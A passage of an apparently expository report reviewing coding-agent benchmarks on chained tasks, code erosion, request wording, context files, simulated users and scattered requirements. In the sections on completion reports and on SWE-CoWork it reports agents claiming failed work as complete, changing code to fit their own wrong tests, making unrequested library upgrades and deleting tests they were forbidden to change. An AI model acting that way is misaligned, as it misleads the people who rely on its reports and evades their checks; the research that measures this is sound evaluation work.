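EvoCode-Bench offers the best evidence on whether later steps are harder in themselves. Agents that started from correct code passed between 52% and 57% of rounds at every position from the third to the eighth, so the later rounds were no harder. Yet agents building on their own code did worse and worse over the same rounds.

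Part of that decline follows from the scoring, because a run stops at its first failure and gets zero for every remaining round. Shen and colleagues therefore measured what share of the failed rounds the same agent could pass when it started from correct code. The share was 15.0% in the first round, 59.0% in the seventh and over 80% beyond the twelfth. The first round has no earlier work to inherit, so its 15.0% reflects luck alone. The increase after that is too large to be luck, although rounds that agents never reached may count as failures and inflate it.

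Models thus succeed less often on all three benchmarks when they inherit earlier work, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the scoring. The models in these comparisons are older than Opus 5.5, so the gap may have changed. *ChainSWE* (2026), which links up to five dependent bug fixes, found that success per bug fell by as much as 70% at the deepest positions. Keeping a history of the earlier fixes helped only slightly.

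### Code that gets harder to extend

Inherited code can work but be so tangled that the next change takes longer and breaks more. SlopCodeBench tests for this with 36 programs that agents build from scratch and then extend, over 196 steps in total. The agents never see the tests, and each step begins with a fresh conversation, so they inherit only the code.

Every agent failed at least one step of every program. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of steps, or 28.1% if tests from earlier steps are excluded. So in nearly half of the steps where it did the new work correctly, it failed tests from earlier steps. Orlanski and colleagues did not restart steps from correct code, so we can't tell from their results how much harder the later requests were.

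They measured tangling with a quantity they call *erosion*. Each function gets a weight equal to its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each, the first function weighs 200 and the other ten weigh 200 combined, so erosion is 50%.

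In one SlopCodeBench run, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written repositories, and the agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the human code. But each step in SlopCodeBench adds a whole new feature to a young program, while the human figures come from sampled commits, many of them in mature projects. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast people's code would deteriorate on the same requests.

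There is also little evidence that erosion caused the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed fewer steps (9.2%). GPT-5.3 Codex wrote much cleaner code under the same instruction and passed the same number of steps as before. Cleaner code did not visibly help over chains of three to eight steps, though it may help over years of maintenance.

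### Work reported as complete

Running out of time seems to explain few of the agents' failures on long chains in Multi-step SWE. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available.

To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from 2,157 steps without showing it which steps had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It gave the time limit as the reason in 3% and left no final report in 19%.

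Agents also reported completion without naming a problem in 73% of the steps they passed, so the message carries some information, but not much:

| Model | Steps failed | Steps failed when the agent reported completion |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Suppose the developer's agent had a 44% chance of completing the billing migration, as estimated earlier from the migration's length. If its reports are as reliable as the nine-model average, a report of "migration complete" multiplies the odds of success by 0.73/0.52, or 1.4. Her estimate should rise to about 52%, which is far too low to deploy the new version without checking it.

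The agents often checked their work, but against their own idea of what it should do. In a task to build the part of a web browser that lays out pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In an email task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with a command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its code to match the test, although the official specification was in its workspace.

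Successful runs checked their work against an independent reference more often than failed runs did. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. A run that passed made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change.

False reports are also common outside Multi-step SWE, though the rate varies widely. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents doing simulated customer service and operating everyday apps. In customer service settings where only the agents could act on the system, they claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In a telecoms setting where the customer could act too, they did so in only 3%. Coding agents that explicitly stated how their work on the apps had gone claimed success in 75.8%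 of their failures.

Using another model to catch false reports of success worked poorly. Advani scored detectors by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a run that was not one, so guessing would score 50%. The best model judge reached 65% on customer service tasks, while a simple program that counted words reached 83%. The judges tended to accept confident closing language and did not check what had changed in the system.

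### Continuing from work that only looks finished

In a chain, a false report of completion does further harm because the next session starts from the faulty work. To measure this harm directly, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected attempts that other agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. They gave these attempts to five models along with the original request, without telling them that anything was wrong. Each model also attempted the same tasks from clean code, so only the starting code differed.

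On tasks from DeepSWE, every model did worse starting from the inherited work than starting from scratch, by between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 72.2% to 20.0%, even though the typical inherited attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

Li and colleagues call the cause *acceptance bias*, meaning that agents assume the existing work defines the task and don't check it against the request. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The models could pass most of those tests when they started from clean code. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's tests, which all passed, and submitted without editing any files. Its closing message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package." No agent discarded the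 inherited changes and started again, although all of them could have.

GPT-6 Sol was a partial exception. Li and colleagues examined 30 of its failed runs and found that it identified the fault and tried to repair it in 11, while three of the other models did so in at most 2 of 30. Finding the fault is evidently not always enough to fix it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told agents which requirements their code had failed, and the agents recovered only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections.

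The developer should therefore be wary of opening a new session and asking the agent to finish the billing migration. If the agent saved a commit after each stage, she can send a test invoice from each commit in order until one fails, then restart the agent from the commit before it. If the agent now completes the migration, it was capable of the later stages, and an earlier mistake had spoiled them. If it fails at the same stage again, it is more likely that the stage is too hard for the agent or that the request leaves out something it needs. In both cases, she should have the agent compare its invoices with the old service's, since tests it writes may repeat its own misunderstanding.

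## What the request says

People often blame an agent's failure on a bad prompt, because the same agent can succeed with a different request. The information in a request, its style and its length are separate properties, though "prompt quality" is used to cover all three. A careless one-line message may include the one fact the agent needs, even when a polite, well-organised page leaves it out.

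### One bug report in five forms

The owner of the online shop in the earlier example could report the missing product in any of these ways:

| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| Problem only, casual | "last product in the catalogue isn't showing, fix it" |
| Problem only, formal | "The catalogue omits its final product. Please correct this defect." |
| Problem and desired behaviour | "last product in the catalogue isn't showing, fix it. every product should appear and there should never be an empty page at the end" |
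| Problem and reproduction steps | "last product in the catalogue isn't showing, fix it. to see it, add 10 products, set 3 per page and go to the last page" |
| Problem and environment | "last product in the catalogue isn't showing, fix it. we're on Python 3.12 and Ubuntu 24.04" |

The first two differ in style but give the same information. Only the third rules out the faulty patch that always adds a page and so sometimes leaves an empty one. The last two are also longer than the first, but an agent that can run the code could discover most of the added information itself.

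### Hard to interpret or underspecified

A request is *hard to interpret* if it contains what the agent needs but allows more than one reading. It is *underspecified* if it omits something the grader requires and the agent cannot reasonably infer.

According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), research on software requirements has found three kinds of ambiguity that cause the most serious misreadings. In "Delete old invoices and receipts", "old" could apply to both nouns or only to the invoices. In "When the service calls the gateway, it must log the error", "it" could mean the service or the gateway. In "Email customers with overdue invoices", the last three words could describe which customers to email or what to attach. An agent can often resolve these ambiguities and find missing facts by reading the code, but if only the user knows a fact, the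 agent has to guess or ask.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared ambiguous requests with incomplete ones. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version and far fewer with the others:

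| Unclear part of the request | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information hurt performance more than ambiguous information in every row. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with complete requests, but they scored zero because each time they also broke a rule that the request had left out, such as a ban on opening protected data. The environment included tools that broke these rules, so the zero is weak evidence of how well the agents work. The scoring for missing goals was also harsh, because an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted got no reply and failed.

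### Real requests and benchmark requests

Real requests may have different gaps from these deliberately degraded versions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026) measured what developers actually write, using SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Kim and colleagues took the first request of each session, kept those that asked for new code or a bug fix, and then removed 871 that a program had written or that didn't describe the task. They compared the remaining 718 with 1,229 requests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They used a model to sort the contents of each request into categories and checked samples by hand.

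| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark requests that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug reports) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug reports) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment details (bug reports) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

In 88% of the real requests, developers stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark requests were that bare. Most real requests (87%) were casual in style, while 94% of benchmark requests were formal. Length differed less, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters and the averages for four common benchmarks ranging from 1,672 to 2,776.

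To measure the effect on agents, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks (192 bug reports and 189 feature requests) to match the real requests in content and style. They kept the codebases and tests the same. Seven models attempted each version three times in the same simple harness.

All seven did worse on the realistic version, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points (6.4 on average). The average drop was 9.1 points for bug reports and 3.7 for feature requests.

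The order of the models also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. But the three had been within one point of each other on the original requests, and MiMo finished only half a point ahead of Qwen. A test of whether the gap between MiMo and Qwen had changed gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. Seven models make 21 pairs, so about one pair should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for the reordering is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the overall drop.

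### Separating content from style

The realistic requests differed from the originals in both content and style, so it is unclear which difference caused the 6.4-point drop. An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, has the same problem. It rewrites benchmark statements as chat-style requests, following patterns in real developers' messages, and Kim and colleagues point out that these rewrites change several properties at once. Suppose a rewrite drops the desired behaviour, cuts the text by half and makes the tone casual, and the solve rate falls by 10 points. Any of the three changes could be responsible, or one could have lowered the rate by more than 10 points while another raised it. Such an experiment can show that scores depend on the request, but not what a user should change.

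RealSWE can, because it also varies content and style separately. Kim and colleagues first rewrote each request in a casual style without removing anything, and then took out one kind of information at a time. Averaged over the four models they tested this way, the solve rates for bug reports were:

| Request | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark statement | 56% |
| Same information, casual style | 56% |
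| Without additional information | 54% |
| Also without environment details | 55% |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54% |
| Also without desired behaviour (problem only) | 46% |

Changing the style of bug reports made no difference to scores on average. For feature requests, scores fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Removing the additional information, environment details and reproduction steps lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, with no reliable drop at any step. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered scores by a further 8.0 points, with a drop of at least seven points for each of the four models.

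Stating the motivation for a feature request added 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 7.1 points, while the other three models gained between 1.8 and 2.8, which could be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation adds less to feature requests because they already describe the behaviour the user wants.

Some bugs depend on the environment. An agent may never find a fault that appears only in one version of a library unless it knows the version. Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 underspecified issues from SWE-bench Verified and found that 65% lacked information about what was going wrong, 12% lacked reproduction steps and 3% lacked version or environment details.

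### How far the eight points generalise

A description of the desired behaviour may be worth less than 8 points when an ordinary user writes it. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-Bench Pro's added lists of requirements into the requests before sorting the contents, so some of what they call desired behaviour may describe what the tests check, which a user who doesn't know the tests could not supply. SWE-bench Verified has no such lists, so a separate result for its tasks would show how much the lists matter.

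The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. A stronger model might work out more of the desired behaviour from the code, so its score might fall less. However, the better models in RealSWE lost more points than the weaker ones, though all seven lost a similar share of their original score. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents that research questions and write reports. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models with complete requests but came fourth of five on average with the degraded ones. These results give no reason to assume that stronger models are unaffected by sparse requests, but they don't show how much today's best coding agents lose on a bare bug report.

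### Long proposals that leave decisions open

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do well when the request is a long, detailed design document. It uses 100 *enhancement proposals*, documents in which open-source developers argue for a major change and outline its design. The proposals average about 5,000 words. The codebases average 2.4 million lines, and the human solutions change about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

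The best two of 28 agents, both using Opus 5, each solved 14% of the tasks, and the average was 3.4%. The tasks are also far larger than those of most benchmarks, so the low scores don't show that the proposals are poor requests.

In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues tested the effect of the request itself. For three agents, they used the human solution to add a list of files and a specification of the program's interfaces to each proposal. Interfaces are the functions and classes (named units of code) that other code can use.

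| Agent | Proposal alone | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

A 5,000-word request can still omit much that would help. Proposals explain why a change is worthwhile and outline how it should work, but they name only 7.3% of the classes that the human solution changes. For example, one proposal describes a new parser for Python, the part that works out the structure of a program's text, but leaves developers to decide how to connect the parser to the rest of Python without breaking anything. A long request can also leave open which existing behaviour to preserve, what to call new functions, and what to do when two of its goals conflict.

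Only some of these gaps make a request underspecified. An agent can find the files that need changing by exploring the codebase, though failing to do so was the agents' most common problem. They typically changed some of the right files and missed others. But an agent can't discover a new name that exists only in the human solution. Peng and colleagues rejected any test they had added that used a new name missing from the proposal, but about two-thirds of the tests came from the projects themselves and were written by developers who knew which names they had chosen. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling agents names that the tests depend on.

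Even with the extra information, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks. Carrying out the design was evidently part of the difficulty, although the extra information may still have left some design decisions open.

### Standing instructions

Developers can avoid repeating information in every request by writing it in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to each session. These files typically describe the codebase, list commands for building and testing it, and set style rules.

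In controlled tests, files like AGENTS.md have made little difference to whether agents solve tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the files the projects' developers had written. These files raised the solve rate by 2.4 points, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Files the agents generated lowered the solve rate slightly, which could also be chance. The evidence on cost is mixed, since *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which such files reduced running time and token use.

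The files did influence the agents. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, the agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But descriptions of the codebase did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

This experiment may understate how useful the files are. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents a detailed description of every task, written by a model with access to the human solution. These descriptions may have left little for a standing file to add, whereas most real requests leave out a great deal.

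*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used the descriptions from the original pull requests and also found no clear benefit. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. But with only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In one project, the context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner, so a context file may save time without changing the result.

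Written rules improve compliance more than they improve solve rates. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents followed 31.6% of users' relevant preferences without written rules, 55.0% with them, and 70.1% when a program checked the rules while the agent worked. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told agents to begin every function with a particular comment and varied the configuration file across 1,650 sessions. The file's length, the rule's position and even a contradictory rule in another file had no detectable effect on compliance. The odds of compliance tended to fall as a session went on, by about 5.6% for each additional function the agent wrote.

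A standing file is therefore a reasonable place for conventions an agent could not guess, as long as someone keeps it up to date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) warns that outdated documentation can cause errors because agents treat it as true.

### "You prompted it badly"

Blaming a failure on the request implies that the same agent, with the same tools and budget, would have succeeded, or succeeded much more often, if the request had been better. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to say what the request lacked and test whether adding it helps.

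One successful retry is weak evidence because, as *Cortex* (2026) notes, a single pass or fail is a poor estimate of how often an agent can do a task. A better test is to run both requests several times from the same starting code. Suppose the old request succeeds in one of five runs and the new one succeeds in all five. If the wording made no difference, the chance that the six successes would include all five runs of the new request is C(5, 1)/C(10, 6), or 5/210, which is about 2.4%.

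Even a reliable improvement doesn't prove that the added information was what the agent needed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that randomly chosen rules helped a coding agent as much as rules chosen by experts. A careful test would therefore include a third request that adds the same amount of text without the missing fact.

The experiments also suggest how often a poor request explains a failure. In RealSWE, agents failed on 54% of bug reports that stated only the problem. Adding the desired behaviour reduced this to 46%, a net gain on about one failure in seven. On LoLBench, the additional files and interfaces reduced the best agent's failures from 86 tasks to 66, a little under a quarter. A poor request is therefore a plausible explanation for a failure, but in both experiments most failures remained after the request improved.

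If a model repeatedly failed on a request that an independent engineer had judged complete beforehand, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. A mistake that contradicts the request or the codebase would also be strong evidence against it. In an earlier example, Qwen 3.8 Max put a command's arguments in the wrong order even though the official specification was in its workspace.

Other cases are harder to classify. Khatri examined failures in which the agent failed only a few tests, and attributed them to poor implementation rather than missing knowledge. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug, which more background information would probably not have prevented. In another, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a failure. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, but a sentence in the request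 about when to renew the token might have prevented it.

The explanation becomes unfalsifiable when someone answers every failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked, without specifying that prompt. A request can always include more detail, until it dictates the patch line by line and the agent only has to copy it. Some request will therefore almost always succeed, so no failure can count against the claim. The opposite view is also unfalsifiable if its defenders attribute every success to a hint.

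Both sides can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what a fair request may contain. A sensible limit is what the user knows or can decide without doing the job: the result she wants, the constraints, and any relevant facts outside the codebase. Finding the files to change and designing the functions are part of the job. By this standard, the file lists in LoLBench go beyond a fair request, and the improvement in agents' results with the lists shows how much of the engineering the agents could not do alone.

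Suppose the developer with the broken billing service had written only "migrate the billing service to the new framework", without mentioning that another program starts the monthly invoice run by calling the service at its old address. If that program is in the same repository, the agent could have found it by searching for the address, so the failure is at least partly the agent's. If the program belongs to another team and the agent had no access to it, the request was underspecified.

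She can test this by adding two sentences to the request: "Every invoice the old service would have sent must still go out. Another program calls the service at its old address, so that address must keep working." She should then run the old and new requests five times each from the original code. If only the new one succeeds, the omission caused the failure. If both keep failing, something else is wrong, even if the omission would have caused trouble later.

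## Users and colleagues as part of the measurement

The developer could warn the agent about the old service's address only if she remembered that another program used it. People often notice what they left out of a request when they see the result, and then ask for changes. Most benchmarks send one complete request and grade the first submission, so they don't measure how well the agent handles a user who explains the job in pieces.

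### What happens in real sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, from the collection that supplied RealSWE's real requests. The collection first appeared in April 2026 and now runs to September. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

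Despite frequent pushback from users, a model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. When people rated 100 of the sessions, the average was 78. The most common type of user was the *expert nitpicker*, who has a stable goal but keeps correcting details. This kind of steering wastes some of the agents' work. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits, because the agent later rewrote the rest or the user discarded it.

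The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to install a logging tool, so they may not be typical. Models also assigned the labels for pushback and success, although Baumann and colleagues checked samples against human judgments.

### How a user simulator works

Researchers test new agents with a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user and responds to what the agent has done. They can't just replay the user's side of a recorded conversation, because a message such as "the old helper function is still there" makes no sense to an agent that has already deleted the function. The simulator typically gets a private description of the goal, a personality, and rules about what to reveal and when.

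*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its simulator on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. It takes 25 tasks from each of SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, and gives the complete original request to the simulator instead of the agent. The agent can interact with the simulator only through messages, but the simulator can search and read the agent's files before it replies.

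The simulator opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once the agent commits a first version, the simulator inspects it, picks one thing that differs from the full original request and asks the agent to fix only that. This repeats after each revision until the agent has received every requirement. If the agent asks about something the original request doesn't settle, the simulator leaves the decision to the agent. The simulator never sees the hidden tests, and its approval doesn't affect the score, which comes from running the original benchmark's grader on the final code.

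In one task, the simulated user wants a networking library to carry several data streams over a single connection. The user describes this in general terms and asks for one change to the agent's plan. After the first version, the user objects in turn to the configuration settings, the usage counters, the function that opens a stream and a missing stream identifier.

### Scores when requirements arrive gradually

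Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the 75 tasks when it got the complete request at the start, but only 26.7% when the simulator revealed the requirements gradually. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The lower figures are averages of two runs, one with Opus 4.7 playing the user and one with GPT 5.5. Both agents also took more than three times as many steps, and they cost 2.3 and 3.5 times as much to run.

These two drops are too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for the other three models, which scored between 21% and 29% with complete requests. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

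To find out what went wrong, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 examine 287 failed runs and give each one as many of five labels as applied:

| Label | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | About a third | The agent added usage counters, but one of them always stayed at zero |
| Forgotten requirement | About a third | The user wanted a notification whenever a consumer of a message queue lost its place, but a feature added later didn't send one |
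| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | About 14% | The agent stored a list of errors as if it were a single error |
| Requirement never revealed | About 12% | The tests called a function with one argument, but the user had only described it with two |
| Regression | Most of the rest | A later revision broke a fallback rule that the agent had already implemented |

Therefore, a minority of the failures came from agents not discovering what the user wanted. A separate check, in which a model compared the agents' work with a list of sub-goals, supports this. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed over 90% of the sub-goals on average, but much of their code still failed the tests.

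The 12% of labels for requirements that the user never revealed probably include many unfair failures. One run can have several labels, so this is not the share of failed runs. Some of these failures may be the agent's fault. Kimi K2.6, for example, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could ask for anything else. Unfair failures also can't explain the whole fall in scores. Even if a fifth of Opus 4.8's failed runs were unfair and would otherwise have passed, its score would rise only to about 41%.

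### How much depends on the simulated user

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user, who had the same goal but no instructions to hold back requirements. In the networking task, this user supplied almost the whole specification in the first message. The table compares the neutral user with the nitpicker.

| Agent | Complete request | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT 5.5 |
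|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

With Opus 4.7 playing the nitpicker, four of the five agents did worse than with the neutral user, and most conversations were nearly twice as long. But each difference in score was only a few tasks. For the two strongest agents, most of the drop had already happened with the neutral user, so gradual disclosure probably isn't the main cause.

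Scores may be low because the simulator loses details when it rephrases the request, including names that the hidden tests depend on. The agents may also do worse when they have to plan, submit and revise in a long conversation. Raghavendra and colleagues could separate these explanations by having the simulator send the original request verbatim as its first message. If scores stayed low, the conversation itself would be the cause.

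The choice of model for the simulated user matters too. GPT 5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but lower when GPT 5.5 played the user. As a user, GPT 5.5 sent more messages than Opus 4.7 and inspected the agent's files about four to five times as often. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that this more thorough feedback leads to better work, but only two of the five agents scored higher with GPT 5.5 as the user. With 75 tasks per run, the change in order could be due to chance, so it would be unwise to rank two agents with similar scores using only one simulator.

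Simulated users can also be too cooperative, and Raghavendra and colleagues cite studies in which this inflated agents' success. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares the safeguards that benchmarks use, which include regenerating replies that fail a check, measuring how often the simulator breaks its instructions, and using real people instead. SWE-INTERACT's nitpicker, by contrast, is too strict. It insists on the exact names in the original request, where a real user might accept a sensible alternative.

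The simulator also can't edit the code, so the test leaves out users fixing an agent's mistakes themselves, which is common. In SWE-chat, users wrote at least some of the committed code in 59% of sessions.

### Which questions to ask, and when

An agent could avoid many corrections by asking about gaps in the request before it starts. *Ambig-SWE*, a benchmark by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, removes details from SWE-bench Verified issues and lets agents question a simulated user who has the full text. Agents did considerably better when they asked questions, but they had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones.

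In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. Their agent, a mid-sized open model limited to 30 rounds of actions, solved 43.8% of tasks when given the full issues and 23.7% after they removed one to three kinds of information from the issues. They then had a separate model question a simulated user before the agent began.

A question is useful only if its answer affects the solution and the user can provide it. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the user no idea what is missing. "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but few users would know. "What URL appears in the error message?" is specific, and anyone looking at the screen can answer it.

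Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to prefer questions that were both relevant and answerable. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the agent solved about the same share of tasks with either model (36.8%). That closes roughly two-thirds of the gap between 23.7% and 43.8%, although the figures come from different samples. Asking more questions often left the solve rate unchanged or lowered it, because the answers added irrelevant material. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer, which is only a rough guide to what a real user knows.

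Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how much time the developer would lose to a wrong guess. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong and the mistake would take three hours of her time, she loses 18 minutes on average when it guesses. Answering a question might take her two minutes. But if the agent can show her a result within seconds and she can correct it in half a minute, guessing often takes less of her time than asking, even if half the guesses are wrong.

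Baumann and colleagues interpret the 3% rate of clarification in SWE-chat as a sign that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning to seek guidance. They may be right, but the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, and in turns that short it may be reasonable for an agent to act first and let the user object. That is a poor policy for a billing migration that runs for hours with nobody watching, so a rate of clarification that is fine for short turns can be much too low for long, unattended tasks.

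### Counting the corrections an agent needs

Two agents can produce equally good code while one needs far more of the user's attention. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure this in *SWE-Together* by counting corrections. They built 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, keeping only sessions with a recoverable codebase, a clear goal and an outcome they could check. After each of the agent's turns, a simulator based on the original user stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something outside the code.

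Each message that says the work is wrong or incomplete counts as one correction, and a milder hint counts as 0.2. New requirements don't count. A run with two corrections and one hint scores 2.2. A model judges the final code against a weighted list of goals, and a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the marks.

| Model | Runs passed | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
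| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Across the seven models tested, those that passed more runs needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. The method partly explains this, since mistakes both prompt corrections and lower the final score. The best and worst models also differ by less than one correction per task. But the result counts against the idea that stronger models succeed only because users put more work into them.

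Wu and colleagues tested the simulator's realism by showing four people pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. In 312 judgments, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. That is good evidence that the messages look natural, but the simulator conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, by a weighted measure. It may have left out some requests because the agent had already met them unprompted. Otherwise, the grader could have penalised agents for requirements they never received. The percentage was similar for every model, so the omissions distort comparisons between models less than they distort the pass rates.

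### Requirements spread among colleagues

In a company, the knowledge a job requires may be spread across several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) describes 101 development assignments in 101 real codebases, each set in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues. The colleagues have different responsibilities and limited knowledge, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent gets a brief handoff note and has to work out what to build, write the code and report what it has finished. Hidden tests then check the result.

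Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the note averages about 200 words, and that the important requirements are typically spread among six colleagues, documents, old chats and a project board. The agent has eight hours. The reference solutions for the assignments add nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two best of eleven models, each passed about 63% of the target tests but completed under 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 seven, while no other model completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged zero messages to colleagues and obtained about 2% of the requirements its colleagues held.

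On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it often never came back when a colleague asked it to wait. According to Cornelißen, this happened in 153 of 450 cases.

Opus 5.5 sometimes failed to implement requirements it already knew. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew. The agent also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. In 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests, agents altered or deleted test code.

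The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, complete requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates on the target tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments. Astra's pass rate rose from about 63% to 79%, and it still completed eight of 101 assignments. With so few successes, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, since eight out of 101 is compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 15%. But the result makes it unlikely that scattered requirements are the main obstacle to finishing these assignments. The size of the assignments and the all-or-nothing grading probably matter more.

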